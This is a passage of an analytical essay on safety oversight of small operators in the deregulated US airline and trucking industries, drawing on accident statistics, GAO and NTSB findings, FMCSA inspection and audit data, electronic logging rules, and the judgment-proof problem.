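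Counting minor accidents gives researchers more data, but many of these accidents have little to do with how well an airline trains its pilots or maintains its planes. In Oster and Zorn's data, more than a quarter of the accidents at established airlines happened because someone hadn't fastened a seatbelt before turbulence. Rose found that experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents (dangerous events short of an accident), but experience had little or no effect on the total accident rate. The inclusion of minor accidents would explain why the studies disagree.

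They also disagreed about which airlines were new. People Express started from nothing, but Southwest had flown within Texas for years and World had long flown charters. When Oster separated the two kinds, airlines with charter or single-state experience had 0.01 deaths per million passengers and the rest had 1.12. This fits the idea that inexperience was the problem, but the higher figure comes from just two crashes, by Air Florida in 1982 and Midwest Express in 1985.

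Because there were too few crashes to study alone, Savage counted accidents and incidents together for 1991 to 1995. The rates below are per 100,000 departures. A pilot deviation is a pilot's violation of a federal aviation rule.

| Airlines | Accidents and incidents | Near midair collisions | Pilot deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| New jet airlines | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
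| Commuter airlines under Part 121 | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The new airlines' rate of accidents and incidents was 50% higher than the established airlines', a comparison based on about 55 events instead of three. GAO also found that jet airlines with less than five years' experience had more incidents and FAA penalties. Savage's quick comparison did not adjust for routes or aircraft, and the new airlines did better on pilot deviations. It is still the best evidence that new jet airlines were somewhat less safe, and a 50% gap is far more believable than a fourteenfold one.

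The commuter airlines in the table, though small, had the lowest rate of accidents and incidents, less than half that of the established airlines. They flew planes with more than 30 seats under the same rules as the jet airlines.

### Do low profits make an airline less safe?

Airlines provide better evidence than trucking on whether financial pressure leads firms to neglect safety. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose 1987) explains why it might. Shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so the owners of a failing airline may cut maintenance and gamble that nothing breaks. But failing airlines are often sold or merged, and a crash would make the company worth less to a buyer, so it is unclear from theory alone which motive is stronger.

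Rose later compared the profits of 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accidents in the following year. Rose measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A rise in the margin of five percentage points, for example from 5% to 10%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal accidents.

The link held for small and mid-sized airlines but not for the largest. Incident data from the 1980s showed a similar pattern, with the same five-point rise going with about 20% fewer reported incidents at the smallest airlines in the sample and 10% to 12% fewer at mid-sized ones. At the very largest, higher profits went with more incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because they can borrow more easily in a bad year, because the public knows more about their safety, or because the FAA may watch them more closely.

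Savage notes that three-quarters of the accident data came from before deregulation, so the result may partly reflect richer airlines buying safer jets sooner. Even the smallest airlines in the sample flew large aircraft under Part 121. Rose had no reliable financial data on commuter airlines, where one would expect the effect to be strongest.

Pilots reported the kind of pressure that critics feared. In a 1986 survey by their union, one in ten said that their airline frequently pressed them to fly planes that should have been grounded for broken equipment, and another 40% said that it sometimes did. The union was not neutral, but Moses and Savage found that pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely than others to complain about training and maintenance, and bias against deregulation would not explain that difference.

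### Did rules or better aircraft close the gap?

The FAA's 1978 rewrite of Part 135 raised the qualifications for commuter pilots to roughly those at the large airlines. It also tightened crew training and maintenance, and it set the first minimum equipment lists for commuter flights. Work on these rules had begun in the early 1970s and had nothing to do with deregulation, according to Oster.

Commuter airlines also bought better aircraft. In 1978, about three-quarters of their fleet had piston engines and 23% were turboprops, which use more reliable turbine engines. By 1994, 72% were turboprops. Planes with fewer than 20 seats carried 80% of commuter traffic in 1978 and 21% in 1994. Savage considers this change of aircraft the main reason commuter flying became safer, and attributes the change to growth in traffic.

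The death rates by airline size allow a rough test of the new rules. Oster says the 20 largest commuter airlines already did what the rules required, so if the rules worked, those airlines should have changed little after 1978 and the others should have improved. The death rate of the 20 largest went from 0.69 to 0.67, while the rates of the two smaller groups fell by more than 60%. The fall came from accidents involving equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the rules were meant to prevent. Oster and Zorn therefore attribute most of the improvement to the rules.

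There are two problems with this. Many of the new rules did not apply to planes with nine seats or fewer. The smallest airlines were the most likely to fly such planes, yet they improved the most. And accidents of the same kinds became rarer at the jet airlines, which the commuter rules didn't cover:

| Cause | Fall in commuter death rate | Fall in jet accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 67% | 71% |
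| Weather | 56% | 60% |
| Pilot error | 89% | 61% |

These percentages compare 1970–78 with 1979–85 in Oster and Zorn's data. One column measures deaths per passenger and the other accidents per departure, so small differences between them mean little. Only the rate for pilot error fell much more at the commuter airlines than at the jet airlines, so the new requirements for pilots may well have saved lives. It is harder to credit the maintenance rules with an improvement that the jet airlines matched without them.

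After 1985 the pattern reversed. The death rate of the 20 largest commuter airlines fell by more than 80%, to 0.12, while the smallest airlines did not improve. The rules were not rewritten again in this period, and to explain the drop Oster points to better equipment at the larger companies.

Passengers were also moving away from the smallest airlines, which stayed as dangerous as before. Oster says that the 20 largest airlines carried over half of commuter passengers. If that was true in both periods, the industry's death rates of 1.27 in 1979 to 1985 and 0.38 in 1986 to 1988 imply that the smallest group's share of passengers fell from between about 11% and 18% to between 4% and 6%. That shift accounts for roughly a third to a half of the fall in the industry's death rate.

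In 1997 the FAA extended Part 121 to planes with 10 to 30 seats, which brought more than 98% of commuter flying under the stricter rules. Most of the improvement in safety had happened by then. Savage repeated the calculation of risk per trip for 1992 to 1996 and found that airlines under Part 135 were only about 20% riskier than those under Part 121. Many commuter airlines had also come under Part 121 before 1997, some by choice and others because they had bought bigger planes.

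### Lives saved on the roads

Savage estimated that deregulation caused between 9 and 12 extra deaths a year in aviation. Three things contributed to the total:

- New jet airlines added 1.3 deaths a year, on the assumption that they were 50% more dangerous than the established airlines.
- Airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy added 2.5. They operated 12% of departures, and Rose's results suggested that their accident rate was about 15% higher than normal.
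- Commuter airlines that replaced jets added between 5.2 and 8, depending on how many passengers would otherwise have flown on a jet.

Cheaper and more frequent flights also led some people to fly instead of driving. Bylow and Savage estimated that deregulation had cut fares by 8.6% and increased departures by 6.7%, and that this reduced car travel by 2.2%. After allowing for the kinds of roads involved, and for airline passengers tending to be safer drivers than average, they estimated that the reduction saved 200 to 300 lives a year. On these figures, deregulation saved at least 190 lives a year overall.

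The number of lives saved on the roads is very uncertain. McKenzie and John Warner estimated almost 1,700 a year, but Rose found this implausible because it would mean most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. McKenzie got 27 a year using the FAA's assumption that only 5% of the extra air travel replaced driving. Even 27 is more than twice Savage's figure for extra deaths in the air.

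However, Savage's figure for deaths in the air could be too low. If Barnett and Higgins were right about new jet airlines, those airlines alone added about 5 deaths for every 100 million passengers, or 15 a year with 300 million passengers. Adding the other two items to those 15 deaths would leave little or no net saving in lives under the lowest estimate for the roads.

The lives saved on the roads matter for judging deregulation as a whole, but they don't make small airlines easier to oversee. Likewise, an AI scheduling agent could make mistakes that a regulator should catch and still leave patients better off than if nobody answered the phone.

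### Who is responsible for a partner airline?

By the 2000s most commuter airlines had become regional airlines that flew for the large ones. Under a code-share agreement, the large airline sells the ticket under its own name and flight number, and the regional airline supplies the plane and crew. The large airlines had the planes painted in their own colours, according to an interview for PBS's *Flying Cheap*. *Growth of Domestic Airline Code Sharing Warrants Increased Attention* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that regional partners operated 61% of the flights that American, Delta, United and US Airways advertised in 2011, up from 40% in 2000.

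On 12 February 2009, a regional plane operated by Colgan Air as Continental Connection Flight 3407 crashed into a house near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach*, the probable cause was the captain's wrong response to the stick shaker, which shakes the controls to warn that the plane is close to losing lift. The crew had failed to watch their airspeed and broken the "sterile cockpit" rule against unrelated conversation at critical moments. The NTSB also blamed the captain's poor management of the flight and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing a safe speed in icy conditions.

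The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash* reported that the captain had a patchy record in flying tests going back almost two decades, and that Colgan had no formal programme for weak pilots. Colgan flew under the same federal rules as Continental, known as Part 121. These rules had brought both airlines up to a minimum standard, but Colgan's training in how crews work together was still less thorough than Continental's. Colgan adopted parts of Continental's programme after the crash.

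A year after the Colgan crash, PBS's *Flying Cheap Sky Safety Lags as Airline Outsourcing Booms* reported that the last six fatal airline accidents in the United States had all involved regional airlines. Regional airlines operated about half of all flights, so if they had been as safe as the large airlines, the chance of six in a row would have been about 1 in 64. This is only suggestive, because people noticed the run after it had happened.

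Continental had no legal duty to check Colgan's safety, though it would have had one if Colgan had been foreign. Since 2000 the Department of Transportation has required American airlines to audit the safety of their foreign code-share partners, according to GAO. For domestic partners, FAA's *Regulatory Oversight of Code-Sharing Arrangements* (2010) says the agency relies on its own direct oversight of each airline. A safety executive at Delta made the same point in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, but added that large airlines spend a lot of time helping partners design safety programmes and making sure those programmes exist.

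This arrangement works only if the FAA's inspections are good enough, and it leaves nobody to check the contracts. The DOT Office of Inspector General obtained 13 code-share agreements and found that 12 offered money for flying on time. Some also penalised airlines that missed their targets. Such terms could make a struggling regional airline reluctant to delay or cancel a flight. The auditors didn't show that this had happened, but the FAA couldn't rule it out because it treated the agreements as purely financial and didn't read them. In 2009 it had promised to seek the power to review them, but dropped the idea because it thought the large airlines were already cooperating more with their partners.

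Some evidence suggests that a large partner can make a small airline safer. Between 1970 and 1980, the commuter airlines that flew for Allegheny, a local service airline that later became USAir, matched the safety record of the jet airlines, while the rest of the commuter industry did much worse. Rose thinks differences in routes and aircraft are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Allegheny may simply have picked the best partners, but passengers would still have benefited from its choice.

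Congress responded to the Colgan crash mainly with new requirements for pilots and the airlines that employ them. The *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* required co-pilots at Part 121 airlines to hold the same class of licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots had previously needed as few as 250 hours. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500, so the new minimum would not have disqualified either of them. The Act also required websites that sell tickets to show which airline would operate each flight. The Inspector General's auditors found that some sites put the name in small print at the end of the itinerary.

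For almost sixteen years after the Colgan crash, no US airline operating under Part 121 had another crash that killed everyone on a passenger flight. Then, on 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people in the deadliest regional airline accident in decades. PSA Airlines, a subsidiary of American Airlines, was operating the jet as American Airlines 5342. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticises the FAA for a helicopter route that ran beneath the path of landing airliners, and both the FAA and the Army for missing repeated warning signs. Mahoning Matters reported that the NTSB did not fault the pilots of either aircraft. The accident is therefore not evidence that regional airlines are badly run.

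A smaller crash eight days later is closer to what critics of deregulation had feared. A Bering Air commuter plane crashed on sea ice off Alaska, killing all ten people on board. According to ABC News' *Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in deadly crash* (2026), the NTSB found that the plane was too heavy for icy conditions and that the pilot had let it fly too slowly. The airline had a history of overweight flights and of under-reporting weights, and the FAA had missed both. Bering Air had grown quickly after the pandemic and the bankruptcy of its largest competitor, but the FAA didn't see this as a reason to watch it more closely. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB had asked the FAA for stricter surveillance of fast-growing airlines.

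## Can a regulator inspect thousands of small operators and find the unsafe ones?

Federal regulators conduct a safety investigation of the average American motor carrier about once every 64 years. They partly make up for this by stopping trucks on the road and auditing new carriers. Together these checks can pick out groups of firms that crash more often than others, but they can rarely show that a particular small firm is dangerous.

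### More airlines, fewer inspectors for each

Between 1978 and 1985 the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 to 148, according to Savage, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. If both sets of figures cover the same airlines, the FAA had about 240 inspectors in 1978 and 220 in 1985, so the ratio fell mainly because the number of airlines grew.

New airlines also added to the FAA's work, because it had to certify each one before it could fly. The 1978 rewrite of Part 135 also required it to certify commuter airlines, their pilots and their aircraft under new rules. The agency later admitted that routine inspection was "mostly left undone" in the meantime. In 1984 it carried out a series of major audits, which led to large fines against some of the best-known airlines.

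Accident rates did not visibly rise during the years of limited inspection. Routine inspections may never have prevented many accidents. Savage raises the possibility that struggling airlines were still benefiting from training and maintenance they had paid for in better years, and thinks the country was "lucky" that no airline on the verge of collapse had a major crash in the early 1980s. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few years with a low accident rate can't show whether routine inspections prevent them.

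The problem returned in the 1990s with another wave of new airlines. In 1996 a jet flown by one of them, ValuJet, caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami. ValuJet suspended operations after reports of poor maintenance, and the case exposed gaps in the FAA's oversight. GAO had criticised the FAA's inspection programmes in 31 reports over the previous decade.

### One investigation every 64 years

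The FAA knew which 148 large airlines it oversaw and could visit all of them. In trucking, there were 787,189 carriers in 2023, and FMCSA and the states completed 12,329 investigations. At that rate, investigating every carrier once would take about 64 years. Only 4,084 of the investigations were comprehensive investigations at the carrier's premises, and 2,217 involved no visit.

Investigators go first to carriers that look high-risk or have drawn complaints, so a firm with a bad record should hear from them much sooner than a careful one. They also investigate large fleets more often, which makes some sense because a visit to one can affect hundreds of trucks. The 5,062 carriers with more than 100 vehicles had 412 investigations, or one per carrier every 12 years on average. Carriers with six vehicles or fewer had 6,999, or one per carrier every 77 to 101 years (FMCSA's size bands don't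 allow a more exact figure).

About 94% of carriers have no safety rating, because FMCSA gives one only after a compliance review or a comprehensive on-site investigation. Of the 45,123 rated carriers, 72% are satisfactory, 26% conditional and 2% unsatisfactory. These percentages are a poor guide to the other 716,558 carriers, because investigators mostly did not choose the rated ones at random.

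### What does a careless firm stand to lose?

Inspections can also influence firms that never have one, if their owners worry about being next. The size of that worry depends on the chance of a penalty and how much it would cost. FMCSA closed 3,650 cases against ordinary carriers in 2023, with settlements that averaged $6,761. (It lists bus companies and hazardous-materials carriers separately, but they add little.) Spread over all registered carriers, the expected penalty is:

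(3,650 ÷ 787,189) × $6,761 = about $31 a year

A firm can save much more than the expected fine by neglecting safety. Moses and Savage (1995), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of United States Motor Carrier Safety Programs*, estimated that an unsafe firm had to spend about 8 cents more per mile to become safer, in 1992 prices, or $8,000 a year for a truck driven 100,000 miles. Careless firms are more likely than average to get caught, but even if they were twenty times as likely, the expected fine would be only about $630.

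Higher fines wouldn't solve this for small firms. Suppose a careless one-truck firm were investigated only once every 64 years, and fined every time. To cancel out a saving of $8,000 a year, the fine would have to be $512,000, which few people with one truck could pay.

FMCSA can also shut a carrier down, which is a much bigger threat than a $6,761 fine unless the owner can re-register under another name. FMCSA's *Motor Carrier Safety Progress Report* (2025) lists 512 shutdown orders in fiscal 2024 after unsatisfactory ratings and 1,437 for unpaid fines. That is about one order for every 400 carriers.

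Customers can add to the pressure. In the 1990s some large shippers, including Chrysler and the Department of Defense, hired only carriers with a satisfactory rating. A shipper with the same rule today would have to turn away about 96% of carriers, nearly all because they have no rating.

Moses and Savage looked for signs that fear of inspection had improved firms that inspectors had not yet visited. Among large carriers, 9% of those first audited in 1986 got an unsatisfactory rating, compared with 3% of those first audited in 1991. That suggests some firms had improved before the inspector came, although there was no clear trend in crash rates over the same years. Moses and Savage's best guess was that deterrence prevented about one crash for every four that the inspection programmes prevented directly. Audits were far more common then. Inspectors carried out 26,000 in 1991, when there were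 roughly 250,000 interstate carriers, so a firm could expect one about every ten years.

### Checking trucks instead of firms

Trucks have to use public roads, so roadside inspectors can check them without finding the firm or knowing anything about it. An officer at a weigh station can check a truck's brakes, lights and tyres, and the driver's licence and working hours. Officers carried out about 3 million roadside inspections in 2023, according to FMCSA, and state employees did more than 97% of them.

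Small firms are checked far more often through roadside inspections than through investigations. Carriers with six vehicles or fewer had just over a million roadside inspections in 2023, or between 1.4 and 1.9 per carrier. The true rate is a little lower because some of these inspections were of local carriers that FMCSA doesn't count. A firm that might go most of a century without an investigation can still expect an officer to check one of its trucks about once a year.

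In 2023, 22.6% of vehicle inspections and 6.4% of driver inspections found a violation serious enough to stop the truck or driver from continuing. The average truck is probably in better condition than this suggests, because officers look for bad ones. *Identifying Dangerous Trucking Firms* (Moses and Savage, 1996) reports interviews with specialist officers of the Illinois State Police, who said that about 60% of their inspections were random and that they made the other 40% because a truck looked neglected or belonged to a company or type of business they distrusted.

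Roadside inspections may not prevent enough crashes to justify their cost. Moses and Savage estimated in 1995 that inspections prevented between 967 and 1,544 crashes a year, or one for every 750 to 1,200 inspections, by prompting repairs and changes in driver behaviour. They put the benefits at 0.87 to 1.26 times the costs, most of which fell on firms whose trucks had to wait. The benefits were small because mechanical faults caused only 6% to 13% of crashes in the studies they relied on, and because a repaired truck may develop another serious fault within months. Some federal researchers thought that bad brakes alone played a part in up to 35% of truck crashes, which would make inspections look much more worthwhile. Moses and Savage rejected that figure because it included crashes caused by speeding and following too closely.

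FMCSA publishes estimates of the crashes that inspections prevent. Heavy Duty Trucking explains that the agency's model gives each type of violation a probability of causing a crash, so the estimates can be no more accurate than those probabilities.

Roadside inspections also give the regulator some information about firms it has never visited, which it can use to decide where to send investigators.

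### Why crash records can't identify dangerous small firms

A regulator can spot unsafe large fleets by their crash records, but small firms crash too rarely for this to work.

FMCSA counted 185,195 truck and bus crashes in 2022 that killed or injured someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. Trucks and buses drove 349.8 billion miles that year, which gives 0.53 crashes per million miles. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the chance that a firm has none is:

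chance of no crash = *e*^(−crash rate × miles)

For a truck that drives 100,000 miles a year, the expected number of crashes is 0.053 and the chance of a year without one is about 95%. If the truck is twice as risky as average, the chance is still about 90%. The difference becomes obvious only in larger fleets:

| Trucks in the fleet | Chance of a crash-free year at the average crash rate | At twice the average rate |
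|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 59% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.5% | Less than 0.01% |

A regulator can learn almost nothing about a one-truck firm from a clean record. Suppose that one such firm in ten is twice as likely to crash as the rest. After a year without a crash, the chance that a given firm is one of the risky ones falls from 10% to 9.5%. After a crash it rises to 18%, so more than four in five of the firms that crashed are ordinary firms that had bad luck.

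Waiting for more data takes too long when firms are small. A regulator would need records covering about 17 million miles from each firm to catch four out of five firms with double the average crash rate while wrongly flagging fewer than one in twenty average firms. A fleet of 100 trucks drives that far in under two years, but a single truck would take 170 years. Similarly, a clinic whose AI scheduling agent mishandles an emergency once every 20 years on average has a 95% chance of getting through any one year without an incident.

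Moses and Savage found the same problem in real data. They identified 518 firms with both a failed safety audit and a poor roadside record, and these firms had about twice the crash rate of all the others. Yet 442 of the 518 (85%) had no reportable crashes in the year before their audit, so a regulator that used only crash records would have missed them.

The records are also incomplete and sometimes wrong. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2007) found that 21% of reported crashes were hard to link to a carrier, usually because the report lacked the carrier's federal identification number. In Ohio, 22% of the cases that the state reported in 2005 were wrong, mostly because the crashes were too minor to count. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, but in the early 1990s the government had good mileage data for only 40% of firms. For another 20%, it didn't know how many trucks they had.

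Asking firms to report their own crashes doesn't help much. Savage (1999), in *Safety Regulation*, reports that the 11% of firms that recorded and reported crashes poorly had a crash rate nine times as high as the others. Part of this gap may exist because a firm that hasn't crashed has no crashes to leave out. But the gap suggests that self-reported figures are least reliable for the firms that regulators most need to know about.

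### Scoring carriers by computer

Because crash records alone are not enough, the federal government's first scoring system, SafeStat, combined them with traffic tickets, roadside violations and the results of company visits to give each firm a score from 0 to 500. According to Savage, a firm that scored above 150 got a warning letter, and one above 225 got an immediate visit. In early tests, firms above 225 had two and a half times the crash risk of firms with no identified safety problems.

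Congress asked GAO to examine SafeStat after a bus fire killed 23 people. The bus company had a long list of driver violations, but SafeStat had given it a low priority. GAO compared SafeStat's June 2004 scores with crashes over the next 18 months and found that SafeStat was 83% better than picking carriers at random.

GAO also found that a statistical model could identify high-risk carriers about 9% better than SafeStat. SafeStat's designers had chosen many of its weights by judgment, for example counting recent crashes twice as heavily as older ones, whereas GAO estimated the weights from past data. The carriers its model picked had about twice as many crashes in total as those SafeStat picked, a difference of 9,500. The gap in crashes is much larger than 9% probably because the model picked larger carriers, which have more crashes because they drive more. The Department of Transportation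 called the idea promising but worried that the model would depend more heavily on faulty crash reports.

In 2010 FMCSA replaced SafeStat with the Safety Measurement System, which relies heavily on violations found at the roadside. It also began sending many more warning letters. GAO reported that FMCSA's yearly contacts with risky carriers more than doubled between fiscal 2007 and 2012, largely because of these letters.

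In *Motor Carrier Safety*, Fleming (2015) told a Senate subcommittee why GAO objected to the new scores. For each of 593 of the 754 safety regulations GAO examined, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation, which is too few to test whether violating that regulation is associated with more crashes. Only two regulations had a strong and consistent link to crash risk in every test. Most carriers also had too few inspections for a reliable score.

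A carrier with few inspections can look unsafe by chance. Nationally, 22.6% of inspections take the truck off the road. If a carrier with exactly that average risk is inspected three times, it has a 13% chance of failing at least two inspections, for a failure rate of 67% or more. With thirty inspections, the chance of a failure rate that high is practically zero.

Fleming also pointed out that most of the carriers the system rated highest-risk did not crash in the following 18 months. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because even a perfect system would flag many firms that then didn't crash. A one-truck carrier with three times the average risk has almost an 80% chance of going 18 months without a crash. A more worrying problem is that the system disproportionately flagged small carriers and those with few inspections, whose scores were the least reliable.

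GAO recommended that FMCSA better account for these gaps in its data when comparing carriers. When GAO scored only carriers with more inspections, the system was better at identifying those that later crashed. FMCSA refused to change its method because it believed the scores were already good enough for deciding which carriers to contact first. But it agreed that any official decision about a carrier's fitness to operate should allow for the weaknesses in the data.

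Both sides had a point. A warning letter costs little to send and does little harm to a careful firm. But FMCSA also published most of the scores, and an unlucky small carrier could lose customers over a score that meant very little. GAO's approach would have produced fairer scores but for even fewer firms, when about 72% of carriers already had no score.

### Do audits make firms safer?

The best evidence that inspection can change a small firm comes from the safety reviews that Congress ordered in 1984, which began on a large scale in 1986. Inspectors spent two or three hours asking managers 75 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the firm could produce six months of records of a driver's working hours. The first visit was meant to educate, so inspectors issued no penalties. Firms that did badly got a second visit, which took 28 staff hours and could lead to fines.

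About 2,000 firms a year failed the first audit and then improved. Moses and Savage found that these firms' crash rate fell by 43% between visits, which would take a typical failing firm from 1.29 crashes per million miles to 0.74. They estimated the benefits of a year's audits at $1.37 billion, just over four times the $331 million cost. Only $30 million of that cost was government spending, and most of the rest was what firms had to spend to operate more safely.

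The audits may not account for all of the 43%. Inspectors may have chosen some firms because they had just had a crash, and a firm usually has a better year after an unlucky one, even without an audit. Moses and Savage reply that inspectors could not fail a small firm for its crash rate alone, and that most of the 518 firms that failed both checks had not crashed in the year before their audit. The second reply isn't very strong, because if only 76 of those firms had crashed, those 76 account for the whole group's crash rate, which could fall a long way just because their luck returned to normal.

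Another estimate by Moses and Savage avoids this problem. They took the audit answers of 233 firms before and after the firms improved, and used the general relationship between answers and crashes to predict a 30% reduction in crashes. On a rough recalculation, that reduction would still make the benefits about three times the costs.

The programme was only about seven years old, so it was also too early to know whether the improvement would last. When Moses and Savage assumed that the benefits would fade over six years, the ratio fell only to about 3.7. The bigger uncertainty is whether results from the early 1990s apply now. Trucks, rules and audits have changed, and FMCSA investigates a much smaller share of carriers each year than it did then.

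*The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits* (Moses and Savage, 1992) found that many parts of the 75-question audit had no relationship with how safe a firm was. Savage later reported that answers about hiring, driving rules and maintenance were poor predictors of crashes. But the 30% of firms that didn't know the rules on working hours and kept no records of hours worked had crash rates 30% higher than firms that complied.

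Audits and roadside inspections are most informative together. In their 1996 study of almost 20,000 firms, Moses and Savage counted a roadside record as poor if officers stopped the firm's trucks more often than average and also found more violations than average per inspection. For carriers that haul other people's goods, the crash rates were:

| Result | Reportable crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
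| Passed the audit, no poor roadside record | 0.55 |
| Failed the audit only | 0.87 |
| Poor roadside record only | 0.84 |
| Both | 1.18 |

Audits and roadside inspections each provide information that the other doesn't. After Moses and Savage accounted for the results of both, small firms no longer had significantly higher crash rates than large ones. This supports the view that firm size is mainly a proxy for how well a firm manages safety.

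But finding the worst firms would not have prevented many crashes. The 518 firms that failed both checks averaged 157,000 miles a year, compared with 1.3 million for the others. Together they drove about 0.3% of the miles in the study and had about 0.6% of the crashes. Shutting them all down would have prevented fewer than 100 of the nearly 15,000 crashes, even before counting crashes by the carriers that took over their freight. Moses and Savage estimated that the firms' excess crash risk caused five deaths a year. That is reason enough to act, but a regulator that wants to cut total crashes substantially also has to reduce crashes at other firms.

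### Auditing every new carrier

FMCSA now does most of its checking when firms enter the industry. A new carrier stays in a special programme until it has been in business for 18 months and passed a safety audit. Inspectors carried out 54,000 of these audits in fiscal 2024, according to FMCSA, compared with 11,968 investigations of all kinds. In 2023, audits and investigations together came to about one for every 11 carriers, close to the rate in 1991. But now a carrier that passes its entry audit may never have another visit.

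FMCSA completed only 50.6% of new-entrant audits on time in fiscal 2023 and 68.8% in fiscal 2024, though the figure rose to 81.2% in the first half of fiscal 2025. Carriers are already driving while they wait for an audit, so a late one defeats much of the purpose.

About 91% of audited carriers passed in 2024, so roughly 4,800 failed. But FMCSA issued 34,969 orders that year to shut down new carriers that had failed the audit, refused it or could not be reached. Even if every failure led to an order, at least 30,000 orders went to carriers that refused the audit or could not be reached.

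Some of these 30,000 carriers had probably closed or never started business, in which case the order only cleaned up the register. Others may have kept driving and hoped that no roadside inspector would stop them. The difference matters for oversight, but the totals don't separate the two groups. The programme's main achievement may be finding out which new carriers respond to a regulator. That is useful in an industry where, as Savage wrote in 1999, it is almost impossible for the government even to find the small firms.

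The high pass rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that most new carriers are reasonably well run or that the audit is easy to pass. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare the later crash rates of carriers that barely passed with those of carriers that barely failed and then corrected their problems.

### Did electronic logs make small carriers safer?

A regulator that cannot visit every firm can require each one to install a device that records the firm's activity. Truck drivers may work only a limited number of hours without rest, and for decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks that were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all long-haul trucks in the United States have needed an electronic logging device, which records driving time automatically. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26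 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, examined the effects of the new rule using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule should have changed little for them. Scott and colleagues compared smaller carriers with eight of these large carriers to see whether the smaller ones changed more.

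Violations of driving-hour limits at one-truck carriers fell by 43% after the rule took effect, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes at small carriers did not fall and may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose by 11.6% for owner-operators and 9% for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks.

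The likely explanation is that drivers are paid by the mile. A driver who could once make up for a delay by driving an extra hour and altering the logbook now has to make the same delivery in less time. Scott told FreightWaves in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that the devices had reduced productivity, so drivers tried to work faster. Criminologists call it "offense displacement" when people who can no longer get away with one offence commit another that is less closely watched. Speeding may be the worse offence here, because it is more strongly linked to fatal crashes than tiredness is.

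The fall in hours violations is more convincing than the rise in crashes. Eight very large companies are not an ideal comparison for someone with a single truck. If demand for freight rose in 2018 and small carriers took on more of the extra work, they would have had more crashes because they drove more. The study also covers less than nine months after the rule took effect, when many drivers were still getting used to the devices. However, Elking (2022) compared road deaths before and after the rule and also found no reduction. It is fairly safe to conclude that the rule did not deliver the early safety benefits the government had promised, but the evidence is not enough to conclude that it made the roads more dangerous.

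Large and small carriers still disagree about the logging devices. In FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, the American Trucking Associations, which speaks for large carriers, defends the devices, saying they improve compliance with the limits on hours. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association replies that they cost more than they are worth. Both claims could be true. Large carriers also have a commercial reason to support the rule, since many had already paid for the devices and had less to gain from cheating.

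Even the improvement in compliance may be smaller than it looks. Device makers certify their own products as meeting the federal standard. FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn* cites trucking executives who said that some devices let carriers edit their logs. One executive said that fleets using these devices ran up to 5,000 miles a week, twice as far as fleets that obeyed the rules. These executives compete with the fleets they accuse, so their figures may be exaggerated. But a roadside inspector who checks an edited log will record the driver as within the legal limit, however long the driver has been awake.

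## Can a small operator escape the consequences of an accident?

Fines and lawsuits make a firm more careful only if it expects to pay. After a bad crash, a small operator may have too little money to pay, even if its owner is honest. An owner may also avoid paying by closing the company and opening another under a new name. Doing this to shed a safety record is fraud, and people in trucking call the firms that do it chameleon carriers.

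### Too little to lose

Lawyers call people or firms "judgment-proof" if they can't pay for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out why they take too little care and take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the threat of a $100,000 judgment has no more effect than that of a $30,000 one. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

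Consider a trucking firm with $100,000 in assets and $750,000 of liability insurance, the federal minimum. An accident that kills or maims several people might cost $5 million. Suppose that new brakes for the whole fleet cost $20,000 and lower the chance of such an accident by one percentage point. Their value to society is:

0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000

The firm and its insurer together can lose at most $850,000, so the brakes are worth much less to them:

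0.01 × $850,000 = $8,500

The brakes are worth two and a half times what they cost, but buying them would leave the firm and its insurer a combined $11,500 worse off. The owner gains only $1,000, because most of the money at risk is the insurer's. The insurer gains $7,500, which reaches the owner only if the insurer notices the new brakes and lowers the premium.

In general, a firm like this will skip any precaution whose cost falls in the following range:

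reduction in risk × (assets + insurance) < cost < reduction in risk × harm

A firm with $5 million in assets would buy the brakes. The small firm and its insurer would buy them only if the firm's assets and insurance totaled at least $2 million.

The same gap lets a poor firm undercut a rich one. The small firm and its insurer bear only 17% of the cost of the $5 million accident, however likely it is, while a rival that could pay in full has to allow for the whole cost when setting prices.

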